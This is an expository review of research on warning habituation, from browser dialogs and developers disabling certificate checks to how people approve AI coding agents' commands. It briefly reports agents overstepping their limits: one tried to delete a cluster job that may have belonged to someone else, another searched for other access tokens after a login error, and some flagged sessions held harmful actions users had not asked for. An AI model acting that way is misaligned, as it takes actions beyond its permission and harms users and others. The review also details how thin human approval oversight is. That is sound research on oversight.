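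In their largest experiment, 2,277 online workers who thought they were reviewing games saw an imitation Windows dialog asking to install a plug-in. The dialog gave the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed the genuine plug-in and 61% the suspicious one, so the misspelling deterred almost nobody. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 60% installed the genuine plug-in but only 32% the suspicious one. Retyping therefore stopped many of the bad decisions and hardly any of the good ones, which is what an approval prompt should do. Printing the name in yellow on black did nearly as well, with 65% installing the genuine plug-in and 39% the suspicious one.

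Those people saw the dialog once. To test repetition, the researchers paid another group to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first only "Yes" worked. Halfway through, the key text changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

| Dialog | Followed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 15% |
| Animation and delay | 59% |
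| Mouse sweep | 58% |
| Retyping | 73% |

The yellow text worked well when people first saw it but was almost useless after repetition. Around six in ten people with the ordinary dialog never pressed "No", even though doing so would have ended a dull task early. They had no reason to distrust the instruction, so this is clearer evidence of inattention than a study in which people ignore a warning they may think is false. However, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledge that some people with the more demanding dialogs may have tried "No" just to escape the extra work.

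The follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), varied how often people saw the dialog before its text changed. *Replication*, by Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), reran part of that study with the original software. The percentages below, calculated from the counts in the 2019 paper, are the shares of people who followed the new instruction the first time.

| Earlier exposures | Ordinary, 2014 | Mouse sweep, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Mouse sweep, 2019 |
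|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

The mouse sweep did better than the ordinary dialog every time. In the 2014 experiment, repetition seemed to have almost no effect on it, but in the 2019 experiment its success rate fell by 18 points between one exposure and twenty. Each experiment lasted only minutes, so neither shows what would happen after a month. By then, people might sweep the mouse as automatically as they once clicked "Yes".

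These designs also take time. Even after practice, the mouse sweep added three to four seconds per dialog, and retyping took longer. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable before deleting a database, but a developer who had to retype `npm test` every time an agent tried to run the tests would have a strong reason to turn the prompts off.

Busse and colleagues suspected that people in such experiments pay little attention partly because mistakes have no consequences for them. In a second study, with 1,236 participants, they offered some people a bonus of 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and took the bonus away if they accepted one from an unknown sender. The 2.5-cent bonus cut the share of wrong decisions by 12 percentage points, and the 10-cent bonus cut it by 14. Participants who lost more money made slightly better decisions afterwards, but the correlation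 was only 0.13. However, judging the dialogs was the participants' main task, and in real use a bad approval may do no visible damage until much later.

Accountability is another possible incentive. Busse and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which people answering email warnings knew that others could read their answers. The approach, which also tailored the warnings to their context, resisted habituation, but Busse and colleagues think auditing the answers is too much work for wide use.

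### Asking less often

Weinberger and Felt varied how long Chrome stored a user's decision to proceed past a warning, partly to reduce repeated warnings. Someone who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm stays exposed until the stored decision expires, so storing it for longer increases the risk. To estimate this risk, Weinberger and Felt measured how often people who had proceeded once turned back when they saw the same warning again, which they called the regret rate.

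| How long Chrome remembered | Adherence | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 56% | 16% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The highest adherence is 70% in the paper's introduction but 75%, for the three-month option, in its full results. Google chose one week because Weinberger and Felt would accept a rise of at most five points in the regret rate. After the release, adherence was 72% across 9.3 million warnings, so the improvement persisted outside the experiment.

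It may not have come from better attention, however, because storing a user's choice for longer also keeps repeat clickthroughs out of the count, as it did in Firefox. Comparing how the groups responded to sites that were new to them would help separate the two effects. The regret rate is also ambiguous. People may have turned back because a long break restored their attention or because they no longer needed the site.

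Allow rules in coding agents involve the same trade-off. They remove prompts the developer would approve anyway, but they keep a mistaken approval in effect.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation among people who review code written by AI agents. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer can approve, send back or comment on. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such requests on the code-hosting site GitHub during seven months of 2025. Reviewing these requests is closer to approving an agent's commands than anything in the browser research, but the reviewers weren't disabling a safeguard, and they could take hours over a decision.

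Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience with agent-written code. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, an increase of 14.5 points. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The increase in approvals was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record, at 6.7 points, or 6.1 if every reviewer counts equally. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often.

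The researchers considered several other explanations. Agents didn't start submitting smaller changes. The median size stayed about the same, although changes of the same size could have been better written. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient towards everyone. In the same repositories, approvals of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agent-written code rose. This comparison is by calendar month, not by individual reviewer, because only 26 reviewers had enough data in both periods.

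Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer, and found that experience mattered more. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to tell apart with as few as ten reviews per person. Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which makes it less likely that one product's improvement caused the trend. But all the main agents received updates that year, so they may all have improved.

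Growing trust in agents could therefore explain much of the result. It would also fit the comparison with human-written code, since reviewers who found that agents were getting better would review only the agents' code less carefully. Habituation fits that comparison less easily. Human and agent pull requests look much alike, so some of the inattention should have spread to the human ones.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely, although such trust can be a sensible reason to inspect less. Approvals and comments are also linked. A reviewer who finds a fault usually has to write a comment, while one who approves doesn't, so better code alone would bring more approvals and fewer comments. Counting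 comments only on approved requests would be a fairer test.

The time reviewers took doesn't show whether they missed more faults either. The median delay between a request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting rather than reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so the study shows that experienced reviewers approve more and write less, but not that they miss more faults. Planting faults in the code would test this, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its test of approval prompts.

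### What a low-value warning costs

If attention falls with every repetition, a warning that rarely matters makes people less likely to notice one that does. The field test by Vance and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the cost. In their statistical model, a typical student with the fixed screen started with odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of rejecting a forbidden permission. Leaving out the effect of breaks, the odds after *n* permission screens were

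odds = 8 × e^(−0.027*n*).

The first screen lowers the chance of a correct rejection only slightly, from 88.9% to 88.6%. After 71 screens, roughly the number each student saw in three weeks, the chance is about 54%. A designer who considers one extra prompt at a time will therefore always conclude that adding it does little harm.

These figures come from 102 students and one kind of warning, and they include any disbelief or boredom as well as habituation. They also count every permission screen, so they don't isolate the effect of the harmless ones. The 2014 laboratory experiment did isolate that effect, by varying only the number of uninformative dialogs before the one that mattered, and found a fall from 47% to 21% with the ordinary design. But the experiment took minutes and involved no danger. The direction of the effect is well established, which is a good reason to remove prompts that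 almost never lead to a "No". Neither experiment is enough to predict how many more dangerous commands a developer would catch as a result.

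## What developers do with warnings in compilers, code libraries and code checkers

Programmers were switching off protections long before coding agents existed. The best-documented case involves certificate checks, which browsers make and which phone apps and shops' payment software also need. In the apps and payment software, the developer decides what happens when a check fails and can remove the check with a few lines of code. The software still seems to work, but it is no longer protected against impostors on the network.

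### Why developers turned off certificate checks

*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) reports broken or missing checks in Chase's mobile banking app, in Amazon and PayPal software that shops used to send payment details, and in several instant messengers. Some of these were accidents. In one Amazon library, developers set an option to "true" to turn on part of the check, but the correct value was 2, so this turned that part off.

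Other developers had disabled the check on purpose. After reading programming forums, Georgiev and colleagues wrote that this seemed to be developers' "preferred solution to any problem" with the libraries that handle secure connections. One poster who kept getting an error wanted the program to accept any certificate, since it would only ever contact one server. That reasoning is wrong, because without the check the program can't confirm that it has reached that server. Another poster thanked the writer of a tutorial on disabling the check for solving "my biggest problem in the project".

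In 2012, Fahl and colleagues found that 1,074 of 13,500 Android apps contained code that accepted every certificate, or accepted a certificate no matter which server name it was issued for. For *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues contacted the developers of 82 vulnerable Android and iPhone apps and interviewed the 14 who agreed to talk.

Five of the 14 had turned off the check because their test servers used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. They needed the change only during development but forgot to undo it before releasing the app. Georgiev and colleagues suspect the same thing happened with the Chase app. Three of the five recognised the danger when told about it. The other two still saw no problem because they had inspected their app's traffic and found it encrypted, but encryption doesn't help if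 the app has set up the encrypted connection with an attacker.

Some of the remaining developers disabled the certificate check because their customers used self-signed certificates. One accepted all certificates because a few users wanted to connect to their own blogs and Android had no built-in warning to show them. Others had never decided to disable anything. They had used a library or framework that left out the check, and learned this only from the researchers.

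Few of these developers were indifferent to security. Only one thought the problem wasn't serious. Ten accepted the researchers' help, and seven of those installed a stricter check than the standard one. People who agree to discuss a security flaw probably care more than most, and half of the developers contacted never replied. Still, the interviews suggest that most wanted to get a connection working and didn't understand what they were giving up.

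Forums made developers more likely to turn off certificate checks. Fahl and colleagues found that most answers about certificate errors explained how to turn off the check without mentioning the danger. Those threads had more than 30,000 views, while threads about making the check stricter had fewer than 600.

Telling developers about the risk afterwards had a limited effect. Fahl and colleagues informed all 78 developers of the flaw and its possible consequences, then checked the apps again three months later. Only 21 developers had fixed the flaw, 51 had not, and the other six developers' apps were no longer available. Nine of the 14 developers who gave interviews fixed it (64%), compared with 12 of the other 64 (19%). The researchers had offered the interviewed developers advice and working code, which may explain part of the difference, but those developers may also have already been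 keener to fix the flaw. Even with help, one company needed two attempts to repair its banking app.

### A warning that came with a fix

An email about a released app arrives after the developer has moved on to other work. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested a warning that appeared while developers were still writing the code. The researchers modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to print a message whenever a program used one of several weak methods.

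The message began with a flashing red warning sign and the name of the weak method. It then showed the line of code responsible, described what could go wrong, and supplied a safer replacement. Instructions for turning off the warning in future and links to further reading followed. Developers could use the safer code, turn off the warning or ignore it, and the program ran normally in every case.

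Gorski and colleagues randomly assigned Python developers to the ordinary library or the modified one. Each developer had two tasks: creating and storing an encryption key, and encrypting some text. The invitation didn't mention security, but the instructions asked developers to imagine an app for volunteers who document pollution and human trafficking and whose devices might be seized. This scenario was meant partly to encourage secure code. The results cover 53 developers, who had been programming for almost 16 years on average.

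| Initially insecure solutions | Became secure | Stayed insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shown | 8 | 3 |
| No warning | 1 | 21 |

With the warning, 73% of insecure solutions became secure, while hardly any did without it. That rate is close to the adherence Chrome later achieved with its certificate warning. In the three cases where the warning failed, developers ignored it twice and tried to suppress it once. Only one person tried to suppress it, even though the instructions for doing so were right below the fix.

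It isn't clear how much the ready-made code contributed. Developers used it as written in three of the eight successful cases. In the other five, they switched to the recommended encryption method but ran it in a different mode, which was also secure. Two of these five developers seem to have changed the mode because they couldn't get the suggested code to work. The warning may have helped mainly by identifying the mistake and naming a better method. Gorski and colleagues tested only the complete message, so they couldn't measure the effect of each part.

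The sample was also very small, and the table counts tasks, so one developer could be counted twice. The size of the comparison group is uncertain. The table has 22 cases without a warning, but other figures in the paper imply that the warning would have applied to only 13 of the insecure solutions in that group. The difference between the groups is large either way.

Of the 115 people who started with the modified library, 90 dropped out before the end, compared with 34 of the 62 who started with the ordinary one. The warning can't explain most of these dropouts, since only five of the 90 had seen it. Counting all five as failures, with one task each, lowers the success rate from 73% to 50%, which is still far above the rate without a warning.

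Other conditions in the study also made developers more likely to heed the warning. The participants were unpaid volunteers who had answered one of more than 38,000 emails or a forum post, and they were more active on GitHub than the average user. They saw the warning only after their code worked, when they had time to improve it. Nothing required them to keep the old method, and they could replace it with a small edit.

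The participants were also seeing the message for the first time, so they had little reason to silence it. A developer who saw it on every run for a month would have much more reason to. Gorski and colleagues left habituation and fatigue for later research. Their experiment shows that developers will often act on a good warning when they first see it, but the low rate of suppression may not last once they have seen it many times.

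### What developers want from a warning

In *Listen to Developers!*, Gorski, Acar and colleagues (2020) asked 25 professional developers in Cologne to discuss a program that used RC4, an insecure encryption method, and sketch the warning they would like to see. The developers, all men, met in four groups for about two and a half hours each.

Nearly all of the sketches were short. Of the 25 developers, 23 included a brief title stating the problem, 20 used colour, and 19 added a link to more information. Most also gave the location in the code and a label such as "WARNING". Only six suggested an alternative method.

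Most of the developers shown the warning from the 2018 experiment thought it was far too long for a terminal. One joked about printing it out as a PDF. Another said he would turn it off immediately or change programming language. Several liked the same content elsewhere, such as in a code editor that shows the details when the developer hovers over a line, or in a report produced after the build. They objected mainly to the amount of text in a window that already fills up with other output.

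About half of the developers were neutral or sceptical about recommending an alternative, because a library can't detect why someone chose the old method. The program may, for example, have to exchange data with an older system that supports nothing else. In the 2018 experiment, however, most people who received such a recommendation followed it, at least in part, and their behaviour is better evidence of effectiveness than developers' stated preferences. But the participants had no older system to support, so the experiment didn't test the situation that worried the focus groups.

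The developers wanted to be able to silence the warning when they had no choice about the method. Several thought the instructions for silencing it should go in the documentation, where anyone who needed them could find them, because people would copy and paste them from the warning without thinking. This would add a little friction to silencing the warning without making the problem harder to fix.

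They also wanted to limit the effects of silencing a warning. Some said it should be temporary and apply only to the developer's own machine. One had turned off a single warning and accidentally hidden two others. Another objected to saving the choice in shared code, because colleagues who downloaded the project would never see the warning. Shared settings for coding agents could hide warnings from colleagues in the same way.

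### False alarms and suppression

A code checker, also called a static analysis tool, looks for mistakes in a program without running it. Checkers can find bugs cheaply, but they often flag correct code, which is called a false positive. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers about why they didn't use these tools more. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but the barriers to using them included false positives and the way the tools presented warnings. Johnson and colleagues recommended giving developers interactive help with fixing the defects.

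The smaller the share of warnings that are real, the more time developers spend on false alarms for each real problem they find. If a developer needs five minutes to investigate each warning and half of the warnings are real, finding one real problem takes ten minutes on average. If one in fifty is real, it takes more than four hours. It can eventually become reasonable to stop investigating, even for someone who cares about security and has not become habituated to warnings.

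Too many messages can have the same result. One developer in the Cologne groups, whose project had about 130,000 lines of code and produced thousands of warnings, said he couldn't do anything with a log that gave each warning a page. Another complained that the one important message could get lost among the rest.

To suppress a code checker's warning, developers can usually add a comment that exempts one line, turn off the rule for the whole project, or stop running the tool. These options correspond to a single approval, an allow rule and bypass mode in a coding agent. A comment on one line leaves the rest of the program protected and lets colleagues see that someone made an exception. Turning off a rule also hides problems in code written later.

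The number of suppressed warnings, like an approval rate, is a poor measure of how careful developers are, because suppressing a false alarm is correct. A researcher has to check the code to see whether each suppressed warning pointed to a real danger.

Even a correct warning may be useless to the developer who receives it. Gorski and colleagues argued in 2018 that their warning had no false positives, because an old encryption method is insecure even when a developer chooses it deliberately. The method is insecure, but a developer who has to support an old system can't act on the warning and learns nothing from it after the first time. Such a warning affects the developer's attention much as a false alarm does.

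Wording also matters, since people have to understand a message before they can use it. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run, report many problems in terse technical language. In *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?* (2017), Barik and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they worked with these messages. According to the summaries by Gorski and colleagues, participants read the messages but found them about as hard to read as source code. So developers who don't act on a compiler's message may still have read it.

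### Messages that stop the work

A program still builds and runs after a compiler warning, but a compiler error stops the build until the developer changes something. Some tools let a team treat warnings as errors, so that developers can't put off dealing with them.

The developers in Cologne clearly distinguished errors from warnings. They dealt with errors because they had to, but one said that warnings "can be ignored at first". Another said he would first get the program to do what he wanted and perhaps come back to the warning later. Postponing is risky with security flaws because insecure encryption looks just like secure encryption to anyone using the program, so there is no later failure to prompt the developer to return to the warning.

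None of the groups suggested making insecure encryption an error. One developer argued that an error means the program doesn't work, and a program with weak encryption does work. A few proposed gradually removing the old methods from the library, and one suggested keeping only the ability to decrypt existing data. Others replied that people who still needed the old methods would not update the library and would then miss its other security fixes, so a strict measure could leave some projects less safe.

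Gorski and colleagues didn't test a version of their warning that stopped the program. Certificate checks give some idea of what might happen, because when one fails, the app can't connect and the developer can't ignore the error. Many developers responded by removing the check. Developers who are forced to deal with an error will often do whatever gets the program running again soonest.

In the 2018 experiment, the warning didn't block anything, yet most developers fixed their code. That case differs from the certificate errors in many ways, including how hard the underlying problem was to understand, so comparing them isn't a fair test of warnings against errors. The outcomes probably differed partly because developers had different options. Those using the modified library were shown a secure replacement that took about as little effort as the insecure code. Those with a certificate error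 had to work out how to make the app trust their test server, while the forums offered a few lines of code that made the error disappear.

Gorski and colleagues describe a user study that also fits this explanation. It tested FixDroid, a code editor add-on that highlights insecure code in Android apps and offers a one-click fix. People with the add-on wrote significantly more secure code than people without it. Like the PyCrypto warning, FixDroid combines a message with a fix, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the fix.

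By this standard, PyTorch's error message for an untrusted model file has a weakness. It begins with how to bypass the check, so someone in a hurry can stop reading there.

### Giving developers a safe way to test

Both research groups that studied broken certificate checks proposed safer ways to do what developers wanted. Georgiev and colleagues advised developers to leave the check on and give the program a temporary list of trusted certificates that included the test server's. They also wanted libraries to describe options by their consequences. For example, the option "verify hostname" could be replaced with "Anyone can impersonate the server. Ok or not?"

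Fahl and colleagues built a version of Android with a setting that turned off the check for one app on the developer's own phone. Switching it on brought up a strongly worded warning. Even if the developer ignored the warning or forgot to switch the setting off again, nobody else was at risk, because copies of the app on other people's phones still made the check. The system also prevented apps from replacing the check with their own code. The researchers tried the system against 13,500 apps and asked developers whether they would accept it, but a prototype couldn't show whether fewer unsafe apps would reach the public.

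Google later made similar changes to Android itself. Since Android 7, released in 2016, developers have been able to list extra certificates for testing in a settings file. These test settings cannot be active in an app published through Google's app store. Google also announced that the store would block apps with some kinds of unsafe code for checking certificates.

In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020) scanned 15,000 apps and found vulnerable checking code in 5,511 of them (37%). Some of that code may never run, so fewer apps may have been open to attack. The researchers also submitted vulnerable apps to the store, which caught only trivial cases.

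They also examined the new settings file. Of 1.3 million free apps, about 99,000 had a customised version, and almost 89% of those made the app less secure than the default. These less secure apps made up only 6% to 7% of the total, because more than nine in ten apps had no custom settings. People who change a security setting are often those who need or want less protection. Use of the file rose sharply when Android began to block unencrypted connections by default, which suggests that many developers used it to allow those connections again.

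Developers had a safe way to test, but the unsafe way still worked because Android continued to accept custom checking code, which could override the new settings in some cases. Oltrogge and colleagues also blame official documentation for not making the risks clear. They cite a 2020 study by Possemato and Fratantonio, who found that developers copied weak settings from websites and that several popular libraries required such settings.

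Libraries can also remove the certificate check without the app's developer knowing. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) reports a widespread practice of replacing the standard check for an entire app with a faulty one, or with none. Apps include a lot of third-party code, so a developer who never touched the check may still release an app without it. A warning about that developer's own decisions would not prevent this.

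Android's experience suggests that developers need to see a safe alternative when they run into the problem, and that it must let them finish the job. If they have to find it in the documentation while the unsafe shortcut is the first search result, many will take the shortcut. The PyCrypto warning met both conditions, at least for developers who had no old system to support.

Claude Code's approval prompt partly meets them. A developer who is tired of approving test runs can save a narrow allow rule for them, but such a rule doesn't help a developer whose agent keeps requesting approval for different commands. For that developer, bypass mode may still be the quickest way to finish the work.

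## Whether developers read the approval prompts of AI coding agents

An approval prompt protects a developer only if the developer reads it, works out what the agent is about to do and rejects the action if it is wrong. Research on browsers and older programming tools gives reason to doubt that developers do this often, but it didn't cover coding agents. In 2026, Anthropic published usage figures and a large experiment, and two groups of researchers asked developers how they handle approval prompts.

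### What a prompt shows

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's approval prompt for running `npm test` is titled "Bash command", after the program that will run it. Below the title are a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command and the line "This command requires approval". There is no mention of risk. The line about approval would be equally true of a command that deleted a database, so developers have to spot the danger themselves.

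The agent writes the description of the command in the approval prompt. Anthropic removes such descriptions before its automated reviewer evaluates a command, so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A person sees the description first and may read no further.

Some prompts concern commands that look harmless. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs many commands that only read files without asking. But it asks if the agent moves to another folder and then runs Git, the version-control program, because Git can run scripts stored there. A developer who doesn't know this may take the prompt for a false alarm. Claude Code also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters, because it can't fully analyse a command that long. Few developers would read that much text.

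Refusing an agent's request takes more effort than approving it. The agent carries on after a "Yes" but stops after a plain "No", and the developer then has to tell it what to do next. Developers can keep the agent working by adding a comment to the refusal, but they have to type it. Chrome's designers instead made the risky choice take more effort.

### What the developer has to judge

A developer has to judge what a proposed command will do and whether that fits the task, but the command's text doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. Depending on the project, those instructions might delete only files that the next build will recreate, or they might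 delete the source code and the project's entire history.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Automated reviewers that judged only the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe twins. A person also can't tell the two apart from the prompt, however carefully they read it, and would have to open the Makefile or script. File edits are easier to judge because the request contains the change.

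In other cases, the command does what it appears to do, but the user didn't ask for it. Anthropic describes an agent that a user had told to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens to use. Developers have an advantage here because they know what they meant, but they still have to stop thinking about the bug they are fixing and compare the job's name with the one they had in mind.

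### Approval rates and rejected plans

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The increase may mean that users became less careful or that agents proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of people still answering prompts may also have changed, since auto mode became available in March. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

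Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It doesn't say how many were dangerous, so neither this figure nor the earlier 93% can show how many dangerous commands users approved. The rate does show that a prompt seldom changes what happens next, since developers stop about 33 times for every command they refuse.

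Users reject far more of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 39% according to the same August post, so they evidently don't press "Yes" to everything. Anthropic suggests that they examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan concerns the work they care about. But plans may also give them more to object to, since a safe plan can still take the wrong approach, and rejecting it early saves work later. A developer who read every plan and command carefully could easily reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the commands.

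A survey of developers supports this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 people who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task, followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to step in more often because an agent has misunderstood the task or handled it badly than to stop it from doing damage, perhaps because those mistakes happen more often.

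### An experiment with planted dangerous commands

To test whether people reviewing prompts catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

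Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The margin of error for the human result is about two percentage points either way.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, which resembles the laboratory results with repeated dialogs. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

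Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Spacing out prompts or showing fewer of them might raise the share who reject the command later on towards the early rate of 17%, but most people would still approve it. They may not have read the prompt, may not have recognised the command as dangerous or may not have thought that it mattered in a test.

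Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so it is uncertain how well they could tell safe commands from dangerous ones. Someone who refused a few prompts at random without reading any would also stop a few dangerous commands. If the testers refused ordinary prompts 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, then the 13.6% of dangerous commands they stopped is more than four times what random refusals would produce, and some of them must have been reading. The 5% they stopped late in the sessions is barely above the 3% expected from random refusals.

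### How far the result applies to developers

The testers had little to lose, since neither the code nor the computer environment was their own. People with something of their own at stake may be more careful, a limitation that also applies to the laboratory studies of browser warnings. Knowing about the evaluation may have made some testers more alert and convinced others that nothing bad could happen.

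It also isn't clear how much the testers resembled developers. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text of its post but "paid developers" in the chart's caption, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The difference matters because someone who seldom uses a command line might not recognise even a clearly dangerous command.

This is a company's study of its own product, published in the post that announced auto mode as the new default. A poor result for human reviewers supported that decision. The gap is large enough that a small bias in the design is unlikely to have reversed the result, but an outside team should repeat the experiment before anyone treats 13.6% as a general figure for developers.

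Every tester also saw the same kind of prompt, so Anthropic's experiment can't show whether people would have caught more with a red warning, a description of the consequences or a request to retype the key part of the command. Retyping worked well in the plug-in experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues.

Evidence also comes from real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Manual approval therefore doesn't stop every harmful action, but flagged sessions are not typical, and the figure leaves out dangerous actions that users refused. A saved allow rule may also have let some of the harmful actions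 through without a prompt.

People can do much better than the testers did in other circumstances. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that handled email and a trip. They approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. They refused about 60% of those seven and approved 94% of the required ones. On average, they took 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

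Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Supervising the assistant was the participants' only job, and they had reason to refuse more than a third of the actions. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The seven actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and people may have welcomed some of them. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The study shows that people can give useful answers to a short series of prompts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of plain language.

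### What developers say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others to see how common the interviewees' habits were. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about permission requests. They could choose several answers, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

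| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file they name | 31.8% |
| Look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that reading every request defeated the purpose of working faster, because there was something to click every ten seconds. An interviewee who read the requests and approved them individually called it exhausting.

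Agents other than Claude Code also ask for approval often. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. They found no way to give approval in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, developers said they check some requests more carefully than others. 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow an action that only reads. Some also said they would never approve certain requests, such as access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

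A developer who skims a hundred test runs and studies the one deletion is using limited attention sensibly, and the resulting high approval rate and short average reading time are no cause for concern. But this works only if the developer notices which prompt is the deletion. In a prompt like the one in Anthropic's documentation, the only way to tell is to read the description or the command, and habituation makes people less likely to read either. In Anthropic's experiment, the planted command was the kind of request that most of these developers say they check closely, yet 86% of testers approved it.

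### Care with code and care with actions

Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who check an agent's code thoroughly also check its commands thoroughly. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved each of seven types of action "without close review", and counted the answers "often" and "very often".

Overall, 64% did so for at least one type of action. The shares for individual types were much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Most of the 64% therefore did so for only some types of action. Some may approve web searches without scrutiny but study every deletion.

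| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Other developers | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of an incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Knew of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between careful code reviewers and other developers is small enough that it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing code is a different task from approving an agent's actions. A reviewer examines finished work and can look at it again later. Approving an action means predicting the effects of something that hasn't happened yet, often in the middle of another task, and those effects may never show up in the code. For example, an agent can fix a bug perfectly while also reading a password file and sending its contents elsewhere.

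Developers who inspected diffs, which list changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That fits the Makefile example, where the prompt doesn't show what will change. However, only six of the 76 comparisons between habits and types of action showed a notable link, and one of those was in the opposite direction. Developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve the reading of secrets without close review. Whether previews of a command's effects would help still needs to be tested in an experiment.

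Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review. They didn't compensate with any of the other safeguards the survey covered. The developers whose agents act most independently may therefore read approval prompts least carefully.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review isn't always a mistake, because many actions are familiar or carry little risk. They didn't ask about allow rules, so developers may have been answering about very different sets of prompts.

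### Knowing about the risk

In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none (20 of 46). Warnings usually rest on the opposite assumption, that people who know about a danger will be more careful.

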